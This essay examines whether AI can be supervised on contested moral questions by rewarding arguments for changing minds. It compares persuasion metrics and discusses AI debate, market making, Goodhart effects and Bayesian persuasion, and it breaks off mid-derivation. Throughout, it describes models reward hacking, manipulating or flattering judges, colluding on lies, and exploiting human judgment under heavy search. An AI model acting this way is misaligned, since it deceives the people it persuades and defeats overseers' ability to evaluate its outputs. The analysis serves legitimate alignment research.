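# Whether AI Can Be Supervised on Contested Moral Questions by Scoring Arguments on the Minds They Change

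## What it means to score an argument by the minds it changes

Companies train language models partly on ratings of their answers. A person or another AI system rates an answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This feedback is called supervision, and the rating is called the reward. A computer can reliably rate the output of some tasks, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. But many tasks, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so people have to check the outputs themselves.

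Contested moral questions are an extreme case. These are questions about what is right or valuable on which informed people disagree and no agreed answer exists, such as whether doctors may help patients die or whether people may eat animals. When a rater approves an AI's answer to a chemistry question, a chemist can find out later whether the rater was right. For assisted dying there is no answer key, meaning an independently known correct answer against which anyone could check the rater's verdict. (Philosophers disagree about whether a correct answer exists at all, but the people training the model lack the key either way.)

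A persuasion score rates an argument by how far it changes what its audience believes. It needs no answer key, because it records a change that can be observed. The dispute is over whether the score measures anything worth rewarding.

### Judges and rewards

The closest existing research is on scalable oversight, the search for ways that weaker supervisors, human or AI, can judge the work of more capable AI systems. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge, the person or model whose verdict decides the reward, picks the winner. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single AI argues one side and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or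 after seeing the answer alone. Those labels could then serve as the reward in training.

Most of these experiments depend on an answer key, even though the judge never sees it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time. Nobody could set up that condition for assisted dying, because nobody could say which answer was right. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) concludes that the need for a ground truth undercuts the use of debate in contested domains. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates in such domains, using 145 questions from collections of moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions. They could report how often each debater won, but not how often the judge was right.

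That gap matters because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is measured, without doing the task better. A coding model might special-case the tests so that a broken program passes. A model rewarded for winning over a judge might learn which flattery works on that judge. Without an answer key, researchers can't catch this by watching accuracy fall while the reward rises, so they can't tell whether the model is arguing better or exploiting the judge.

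### Four ways of counting

The conversion rate is the share of a claim's opponents who support it after hearing an argument. Net swing is the change in the share of the whole audience that supports the claim. Public debates often use net swing to pick a winner. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule used in one American series, Intelligence Squared. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side that gains more percentage points wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 points and the side against gained 5.

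Conversion rate and net swing can rank arguments in opposite orders. In a hypothetical audience of 100 people, 30 support a claim, 50 oppose it and 20 are undecided. Argument A wins over 10 opponents and 10 undecided people and loses no supporters. Its conversion rate is 10 out of 50 opponents, or 20%, and its net swing is +20. Argument B wins over 15 opponents but turns 12 supporters into opponents, so its conversion rate is 30% but its net swing is only +3.

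Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly use a third score, the average shift. They ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the argument, then average the changes. Suppose that in the same audience supporters start at 80, undecided people at 50 and opponents at 20. Then A produces an average shift of +9 and B one of +1.8. A third argument, C, moves every opponent from 20 to 40. It produces the largest average shift of the three, even though nobody changes sides.

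| | Argument A | Argument B | Argument C |
|---|---|---|---|
| For / against / undecided afterwards | 50 / 40 / 10 | 33 / 47 / 20 | 30 / 50 / 20 |
| Conversion rate | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Net swing | +20 | +3 | 0 |
| Average shift (0–100 scale) | +9 | +1.8 | +10 |

Even a small change in the denominator can reverse a ranking. Economists use a relative of the conversion rate, the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow, in *Persuasion*, define over everyone who receives a message and is "not already persuaded". That group includes the undecided. Their formula is

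$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares who end up on the message's side in a group targeted with it and in a control group, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group that actually received it, and $y_0$ is the share who would have been on that side anyway. If everyone in the audience hears argument A and nobody in an identical control group does, the rate is 0.20 divided by 0.70, or about 29%. For B the formula gives 0.03 divided by 0.70, about 4%, although B in fact won over 15 of the 70 people available to it, or 21%. The 12 defectors account for the difference. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, show that when some people move against a message (they call this backlash), a figure computed from group totals is only a lower bound on the true rate. So anyone who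 wants to know what B did has to follow individuals.

*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, found six in which one side won on net swing but the other won over a larger proportion of both its opponents and the undecided. In a June 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side in favour converted 44% of its opponents and lost 26% of its own supporters to the other side. It still lost on net swing because it had started with 57% of the room against 25%, and so had more supporters to lose. The starting split affects both measures. Sides in favour that began with at least 60% support lost six debates out of seven on net swing, whereas sides that began with half the room nearly always won on the proportional measure.

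Debate experiments with AI judges usually report a fourth score, the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. A rate of 0.5 means the two debaters are equally persuasive. The win rate counts verdicts rather than changes of mind, so a debater whose judge agreed from the start can win without changing the judge's mind. For that reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what the judges believed before the debate. In the invented audience, if the undecided abstain, the claim wins the vote 50 to 40 after argument A but loses it 33 to 47 after argument B, even though B has the best conversion rate.

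All of these numbers can include changes that the argument didn't cause, because people give different answers on different occasions for no particular reason. If a tenth of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents in the invented audience switched sides at random, an argument nobody had listened to would get a conversion rate of 10% and a net swing of +2. A control group removes most of this noise, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures the average shift against one for most of its results. A harder problem is that the source of an argument may matter more to its persuasiveness than its content or quality, as the philosopher Dutilh Novaes argues in *Can arguments change minds?*. If so, a persuasion score describes an argument as delivered by a particular speaker to a particular audience, rather than the argument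 alone.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose two people's support for legalizing assisted dying rises from 20 to 80, so that each adds 60 points to the total. One had never thought much about what some terminal patients go through, and after reading several accounts she no longer found her objection convincing. The other changed position after hearing a made-up statistic and a hint that only heartless people oppose the law.

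Most people would call the second case manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts it with persuasion, which offers reasons that people can examine and reject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion and call the rest "rational persuasion". Their terms differ from Simon's, but they draw roughly the same distinction.

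A before-and-after survey cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", since the belief changes it detects may come from persuasive and manipulative cues alike. To study manipulation, they also have to count the manipulative cues in what the model wrote.

Reading the conversation is of limited help in telling rational persuasion from manipulation, though. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Even a true statement may manipulate through its framing. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has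 a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make this kind of nudge manipulative.

The same entry raises a difficulty that is especially serious for moral questions. Making someone feel guilty about a choice is a standard example of manipulation, but perhaps not if the choice is seriously immoral. Whether slaughterhouse footage manipulates its viewers or makes them feel something they ought to feel may then depend on whether eating meat is wrong, which is the question being argued. A neutral referee who wanted only to exclude manipulative arguments might have to answer the moral question first.

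### How a deliberative poll works

Another approach is to control the conditions under which people change their minds. The best-known model is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

1. The organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of proposals.
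2. They invite members of the sample to a common event, typically over a weekend, and send them briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators.
4. Each group draws up questions, and competing experts and politicians answer them in sessions of the whole assembly.
5. Participants answer the original survey questions again.

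Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe a version of the poll with an extra questionnaire on arrival, which separates changes before the event from changes during it. The organisers usually publish the results as net swings. In a British poll in January 2010, for instance, support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40% to 51%. The Lab interprets such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged.

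In a deliberative poll, the whole package of briefing, discussion and expert answers moves people, so nobody can use the two surveys to score individual arguments. To score an AI, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the shifts in people's views after conversations with a chatbot with the shifts in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. A process-based score would go further and count a change of mind only if it came about under stated fair conditions.

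### Three uses and four positions

Much of the disagreement about persuasion scores comes from treating three different uses of them as one. The most demanding use is as a reward in training, which pushes the system to raise the score by any means available. Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to this to see how persuasive AI could become. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a listener's belief, then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted shift.

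Researchers can also use a score to evaluate a finished model, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 participants in three countries. Hewitt and colleagues want their benchmark used only for evaluation and warn against optimising models for it. A model could move people in the approved direction with faulty arguments, as they explain in a companion essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*. They do not favour rewarding a model for leaving views unchanged either, since it might stop people from reconsidering when they wanted to.

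The mildest use of such a score is to help people who are deliberating among themselves. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies take a lot of their participants' time, which partly motivates the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. In *Beyond argumentation*, an AI asks people Socratic questions about abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. In work like this, a score might help organisers choose which arguments or questions to show a group. A bad score would waste the group's time or bias its discussion, but people could still reject what they were shown.

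There are four positions on whether changed minds can be used to supervise an AI on moral questions. Supporters of rewarding an AI for changing minds say that good arguments win over opponents more dependably than bad ones when both sides can reply, so changed minds are the best evidence available when there are no known correct answers to check against. Critics expect a system trained this way to learn whatever changes minds most easily, which will often be manipulation. Advocates of a process-based score would count only minds that were changed fairly. Others would instead reward arguments or statements that people from opposing camps can agree on.

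## The case for rewarding arguments that change minds

The supporters' case depends on letting the other side reply, because bad arguments can win people over when nobody contradicts them. Supporters expect a bad argument to lose its effect once somebody explains what is wrong with it. Researchers have proposed two training schemes that rely on this. Debate rewards an AI for winning a judge's verdict, while market making rewards it directly for changing what a person will believe. Both schemes need people who can recognise a good argument, and supporters can draw on psychology and the history of moral reform to argue that people can do this.

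### Debate

People can't always tell whether an AI's answer is right, even after the AI has explained it, because the flaw may be too subtle for them to spot. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might any criticism of that criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to let two AI systems fight this out in a game:

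1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and training teaches each to maximise its chance of winning.

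In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind at every step, and the debate ends when one debater sees no way to change it again. Good debaters go straight to the point that decides the choice instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali, so a short exchange can stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments.

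In debate, the reward depends on the judge's final verdict, however often the judge wavered before reaching it. Irving and colleagues treat it as a warning sign that the method isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. Experimenters can check for this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything else that is true, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed it shows a dog, so he has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Each explanation commits Bob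 to more claims about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice shows it to the judge.

If the premise holds, two well-matched debaters should both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Developers can keep them matched by using the same model for both. Neither debater has to defend an assigned side, as a lawyer or a student debater does, so the game never rewards anyone for defending an assigned falsehood.

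Irving and colleagues back this up with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. They replace the judge with a weak verifier, a program $H$ that can only run fast checks, and the debaters with provers of unlimited power. (Fast here means in polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Working alone, $H$ can answer the questions in the class known as P. If one prover hands it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Two provers who take turns let it decide questions of the form

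$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, can the first debater make an opening statement, and then answer whatever the opponent replies at each turn, so that $H$ ends up accepting the claim? If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

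Counting primes shows how a weak verifier can catch a strong liar. Alice says how many primes there are below a billion and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the verifier $H$ can check.

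The last step matters most for moral questions. A debate about assisted dying might come down to a fact that somebody can look up, such as how often doctors misjudge how long a patient has left. It might also come down to whether a patient's right to choose outweighs a risk to other patients, and then the judge has no fact to check. Irving and colleagues remark that debating a coin flip is useless if the coin stays hidden. Their theorem also takes the verifier as given. A verifier that accepted different final claims would make a different answer "correct", so perfect debaters in front of a prejudiced judge might only work out what the prejudice implies.

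They saw at least part of this difficulty. They wrote that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may not let go of wrong moral sentiments. They left the matter to future experiments and suggested, as one possibility, picking a subject on which people who answer alone tend to be biased and checking whether the bias changes as the debate goes from one step to two or three.

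The first worry the paper lists is that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The proposed remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, and giving more weight to better judges, who could be identified by comparing them with the majority or testing for traits such as open-mindedness. But on a moral question, the majority's view may be what is in dispute.

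Another worry is that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. Irving and colleagues agree that it sounds like training for deception, but they think the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for honesty, would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check the debaters against, so they could collude on a consistent set of lies. Irving and colleagues would rather rely on an opponent who gains by exposing the lie.

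### Market making

In "How to buy a truth from a liar", Katja Grace proposed paying a liar whenever something they tell you changes your mind. This uses a persuasion score alone as the reward. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a similar idea, with two models and a person in place of the liar and the buyer.

One model, the predictor, estimates what probability the person will give to a claim at the end of the process. The other model, the trader, sees this estimate and writes an argument intended to make the person think something as different from it as possible, in either direction. The predictor then revises its estimate, the trader tries again, and they continue until the estimate stops moving. At the end the person considers all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$. If $p_t$ is the estimate just before the trader's argument number $t$, the scores for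 that step are

$$\text{trader's reward} = |p_{t+1} - p_t|$$

$$\text{predictor's loss} = -p^* \log p_t - (1 - p^*) \log (1 - p_t)$$

The predictor's loss is smallest when its estimate equals $p^*$, so its best strategy is to predict the person's final view. The trader's reward depends only on how far the estimate moves.

Here is an invented run on the claim that the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die:

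| Argument the trader adds | Estimate afterwards | Trader's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.40 | – |
| Some patients have pain that no treatment relieves | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Frail patients may choose death to spare their families trouble | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| A second doctor could confirm that the choice is free | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The trader can't think of any other argument that moves the estimate, and the person does settle on 0.56 after reading all three. The trader has collected 0.46 for a net movement of 0.16, and it earned most of the 0.46 with an argument whose effect the next one halved.

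Training should change this. After many runs, the predictor learns to start near 0.56 and stay there when it is given the argument about pain, because it has learned how the person will respond to what comes next. The trader then gets no reward for that argument and has to find something that the predictor did not anticipate and that later arguments won't undo. Supporters of mind-changing rewards should like this feature best, since a misleading argument stops being rewarded once the predictor has learned that an effective rebuttal exists. After training, the developers discard the trader and keep the predictor, which ought to predict what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument.

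The name comes from prediction markets, in which people trade shares that pay a dollar if a claim turns out to be true. Suppose a trader can act to change the claim's probability from the current price $p$ to $q$. If $q$ is higher, buying "yes" shares beforehand earns an expected profit of $(q-p)/p$ per dollar, or 75 cents when the probability goes from 0.40 to 0.70. If $q$ is lower, buying "no" shares earns $(p-q)/(1-p)$. A stable price therefore suggests that no such action remains. Hubinger calls these actions "manipulations" and then replaces them with arguments. The payoff formula is the same for both, which suits the analogy but is also what critics of persuasion scores fear.

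Paul Christiano had already considered and abandoned Grace's bargain, because a liar who thinks ahead would break the information into tiny pieces to collect more money. Similarly, a trader with good arguments on both sides could alternate between them and get paid each time the person's view shifted. Hubinger's answer is to require a myopic trader, which optimizes only for the reward from its current argument and so has no reason to hold anything back. He suspects this is easier to enforce than it sounds, since checkers would only have to establish whether a model plans ahead at all, not how far.

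The objection most relevant to moral questions came from a commenter on Hubinger's post, who liked the idea of looking for the point at which a person stops changing their mind but worried that the person could settle on a wrong view. Hubinger didn't dispute this. He allowed that some bad arguments might convince people more than any good argument could, even after they had heard every possible reply. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a version with a language model in the person's place. They also concede that the trader's incentive could lead it to make deceptive arguments.

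A supporter can defend the procedure for moral questions, though not for chemistry, even though it finds only what someone would believe after hearing everything. Hubinger describes the end point as a sort of reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' name for a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict. Some philosophers think moral inquiry can't aim any higher, so on their view this limit is not a serious flaw. But someone with different values might hear the same arguments and settle at 0.20, and the procedure can't choose between the two results. The defense also holds only if the arguments are what changed the person's mind.

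Commenters also questioned whether the process would settle at all. The trader may be able to talk the person out of every answer, including the true one. Or settling may take too long. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries since and are still confused, so a process that stopped after a fixed number of rounds might record little beyond that person's background and temperament. Hubinger would run the training until the estimate converged, but he couldn't say what the model would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it had seen.

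There is also a cheap way to make the process settle. If the trader's first message shifts the person a long way and persuades them to read no further, the estimate will never move again. (The commenter who thought of this added that debate seems to have the same problem.)

Another commenter pointed out that market making requires more of the person than debate does. A debate judge has to say which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without an opponent's help in weighing them, unless the trader happens to provide it.

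### Why people might be good judges

Psychologists have much evidence that people reason badly, and especially that they look for reasons to keep believing what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, accept most of this evidence but think it describes how people produce arguments rather than how they evaluate other people's.

The argumentative theory of reasoning starts from a problem in the evolution of communication. Speakers can often gain by misleading listeners. Listeners who believed everything would be exploited, while listeners who believed only those they already trusted would miss a lot of useful information. Arguments help because a speaker can show that a conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts, and the listener can check. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, a speaker should be one-sided, since looking for flaws in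 your own case doesn't help you convince anyone. A listener should be able to tell strong arguments from weak ones, because otherwise listening wouldn't have been worth the risk.

A discussion among people who disagree then divides the work efficiently, with each person making the best case for one view and the others testing it. AI debate has a similar design, with the judge in the listener's role. Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win even on problems that have no provable solution, though they add that this may not be enough for the truth to win.

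This expectation depends on a condition that contested moral questions often fail to meet. Mercier and Sperber write that people can assess arguments without bias "provided they have no particular axe to grind". People with an opinion to defend try to refute the other side's arguments. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber discuss, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of its deterrent effect that used almost identical methods. Participants rated the study that contradicted their own view as much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber argue that these readers were producing rebuttals rather than really evaluating the studies.

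Supporters of a persuasion score can point out that opponents of a claim look harder than anyone else for flaws in an argument for it, so an argument that changes an opponent's mind has held up under close scrutiny. That is a reason to prefer the conversion rate over net swing, which also rewards winning over people who had no view to defend. However, many good arguments will have a conversion rate close to zero. The reasoning also doesn't apply to appeals that work on people without their noticing, because people don't scrutinize what they don't notice.

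The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raised a more basic difficulty in 2001. He thinks that intuitions and emotions drive moral judgment and that reasoning supplies a justification afterwards, according to *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of Mercier and Sperber's later book *The Enigma of Reason*. If he is right, an argument that changes someone's moral view may have done so by stirring up a different feeling, and its quality may have mattered little. Mercier defended moral reasoning in *What good is moral reasoning?* (2011). He argued that the same theory that predicts people will rationalise when they think alone also predicts that they will respond to other people's arguments, so groups can converge on better moral judgments. His reply lets experiments address the disagreement, although experimenters would still need a way to tell which moral judgments are better.

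Stafford gives a further reason for confidence in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay from December 2025. People hear from more than one side, and they stop trusting a source that turns out to be unreliable. He concludes that all persuasion has to work "with the grain of reality", so a persuader may succeed against the facts for a while, but whoever has the truer case has the advantage. This is more plausible for facts than for values. Fact-checkers can expose an invented statistic about assisted dying, but they can't expose a bad weighing of freedom against risk in the same way. Stafford's mechanism also takes time to work, and a training process that rewarded each changed mind immediately would not penalize the model for the trust it lost later.

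### The argument from moral progress

A persuasion score has something to reward only if arguments sometimes change people's moral views. Kumar and May (2023), in *Why Bother with Political Arguments?*, argue that moral argument has changed whole societies. Their main example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Congress voted to protect it with the support of many Republicans, which they say would have been impossible ten years earlier. Many people had found out that a friend or relative was gay. They reasoned that this person didn't deserve to be stigmatised, and then that other gay people didn't either. Mercier and Sperber similarly attribute the abolition of slavery to intense public argument.

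Kumar has developed this account at greater length with the philosopher Richmond Campbell, under the name consistency reasoning. A person notices that she judges two cases differently although she can see no morally relevant difference between them. She then has to live with the inconsistency or revise the judgment that seems less tenable. The method does not guarantee that she will revise the right one. Kumar and Campbell expect progress when people also have accurate beliefs about the world, for instance about what another group suffers.

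Kumar and May say that for moral arguments to change minds, people have to trust and respect whoever is arguing with them, and they need time. They compare moral arguments to avocado seeds, which can take a dozen years to bear fruit. A survey taken straight after a conversation would miss such delayed effects. So even if its supporters are right about history, a score based on immediate changes could undervalue some of the best arguments.

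Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt that anyone knows whether moral reasoning directly caused these changes, with large numbers of people reasoning their way to new beliefs. Reasoning might instead have been an indirect cause, if a few people reasoned and the rest followed because of prestige, legal pressure or conformity. It is hard to tell the two apart in historical cases. To show that public arguments changed minds directly, a historian would need to know that the people who heard them were the ones who changed, and that they changed afterwards. Many reformers may have spoken up only once opinion was already moving their way. A third factor could also explain both the arguments and the change in opinion, such as growing prosperity, which may leave people with more attention for the interests of others.

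Even a proven link between what people learned and what they came to believe would not show how the learning changed their beliefs. Learning how another group suffers can make people feel sympathy, guilt or outrage, and Rehren and Blunden think these feelings explain the change at least as well as consistency reasoning does. They conclude only that the evidence gives no reason to be more or less confident in Kumar and Campbell's account. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann uses the example of abolition to argue that changes in belief were deeply intertwined with changes in institutions and social practices, which makes it hard to credit the arguments alone.

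Abolition and gay rights are also limited evidence for a persuasion score, because in both cases the arguments that eventually won are ones most people now accept. Such a score works only if good arguments win more often than bad ones, and testing that would also require counting the bad moral arguments that persuaded people. Mercier and Sperber similarly warn against judging reasoning by its triumphs, because its failures are often far less visible.

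## The case that conversion rates reward manipulation

Critics of persuasion scores can accept that people usually tell good reasons from bad ones in everyday life. They claim that this ability would fail once a machine searched through enormous numbers of arguments for the most persuasive ones.

### Searching past the limits of human judgment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Ngo was encouraged by Mercier and Sperber. He thought that if human reasoning developed in contests between speakers and listeners and can still do science, then debate between AIs might also lead towards the truth. Yudkowsky thought such contests were a reason for pessimism, because listeners would have evolved defences only as strong as they needed against other people, the only persuaders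 they met.

He imagined an AI that writes sentences, each of which a human operator rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. To isolate the problem, he assumed that the AI doesn't plan ahead, doesn't try to seize the rating button and wants only a high rating for its next sentence. He argued that it would still go wrong, because the operator's ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Making the AI search less hard would defeat its purpose, because people would want it only if its sentences earned higher ratings than a person's, and that requires searching harder than a person does.

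His main illustration is an early search engine that ranks web pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". At first it finds recipes quite well, because people wrote the pages without thinking about the ranking. Then spammers learn to fill their sales pages with the word. Word counts helped identify recipes among the pages that already existed, but not among pages made to exploit the ranking. A persuasion score could fail in the same way. Suppose researchers collected human-written essays on assisted dying and found that the better-reasoned ones converted more opponents. They could infer little from this about the arguments a model would find after training on the score.

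Reviewers might not recognise the new arguments as tricks either. Yudkowsky compares them to Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory in which a program writes to one location repeatedly until a bit in a protected location nearby flips. Someone unfamiliar with the effect could read the program's code and see no reason it should work.

Yudkowsky gives no estimate of where the limit of human judgment lies, and a system might be useful while staying well below it. His argument also applies much more to training on a persuasion score than to other uses of the score. Researchers who use it to compare five finished models have only five options to choose from, and the developers may not have trained any of those models to raise the score.

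### Quality and exploitation

A simple model makes the argument exact. Suppose an argument's score $S$ is the sum of its quality $Q$ and its exploitation $E$, which is whatever it gains by working on the audience's weaknesses. The two are independent and normally distributed around an average of zero. Then the expected quality of an argument that scores $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} \times s$$

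If exploitation has a variance of 3 and quality has a variance of 1, we should expect a quarter of an argument's score to come from quality. An argument that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 1 and an expected exploitation of 3. About one in eight such arguments is below average in quality.

Searching harder raises both parts of the score. If a system drafts many arguments and submits the one with the highest score, these are the results to expect:

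| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's exploitation | Quality of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

This is partly encouraging for supporters, because choosing by score still gets half the quality that choosing directly by quality would, which is much better than choosing at random. A developer can reduce the amount of exploitation by limiting the search, though exploitation's share of the score stays at three quarters.

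Quality and exploitation may not be independent, however. A speaker who has three minutes and spends two of them flattering the audience has only one left for reasons. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when the two are related. If their variances are $a$ and $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

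They derive this for very high scores and for quality that varies more than exploitation, but for normal distributions it holds at any score. If quality has a variance of 1 and exploitation a variance of 3, a covariance of −1 makes the fraction zero, so a high score is no evidence of quality. If the covariance is more negative, the highest-scoring arguments are worse than average. A covariance of +1 raises the fraction only from a quarter to a third.

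The normal distribution also makes extreme values very rare, but extremely effective tricks may be more common than it implies. Suppose one draft out of 10,000 contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score, whatever the quality of the argument. Without the trick, the winner would score about 7.7 and have a quality of about 1.9. With the trick, that draft almost certainly wins, and its expected quality is zero.

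*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for errors that are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If quality has sufficiently thinner tails, the expected quality of whatever scores above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. A very high score then probably comes from one enormous error, whereas with thin-tailed errors it usually requires some real quality as well. The outcome is even worse if the strongest tricks tend to accompany the weakest arguments. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of this kind in which selecting for a high score drives expected quality to its minimum.

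Developers usually try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for drifting far from its original behaviour during training. Kwa and colleagues show that the standard penalty, based on KL divergence, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model that behaves normally nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an extreme exploit, incurs almost no penalty and still receives a huge average reward.

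It is unclear how likely this is for a persuasion score. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that predict human ratings, and found that the ratings mostly looked thin-tailed. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, and a conversion rate can't exceed 100%. But the bound only limits how high a trick can score, so a trick that converted nearly everyone would still outscore an honest argument that converted a fifth of the audience.

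### Honest evidence and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader has considerable scope to exploit listeners even when false statements are banned and the listeners reason perfectly.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

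With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
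| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She has heard nothing false and made no mistake in reasoning. But she gets only 70 verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. A perfect investigation would have let her get all 100 right.

Since the judge starts out ready to acquit in every case, the prosecutor's investigation has a conversion rate of 60% and the perfect one has a conversion rate of 30%. He scores twice as high with the investigation from which she learns less. This happens because a conversion rate counts only whether someone has crossed a threshold. The prosecutor gains nothing by making the judge more than 50% sure of guilt, so he designs the investigation to bring her just to 50% for more defendants. Making her surer that other defendants are innocent doesn't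 lower his score, because she was going to acquit them anyway. Net swing and the win rate also count threshold crossings, so they create the same incentive.

The average shift is different. The judge's belief ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, which averages 30%, exactly where it started. No other investigation could have changed that average. If $G$ stands for guilt and $m$ for each possible result, an ideal reasoner's beliefs satisfy

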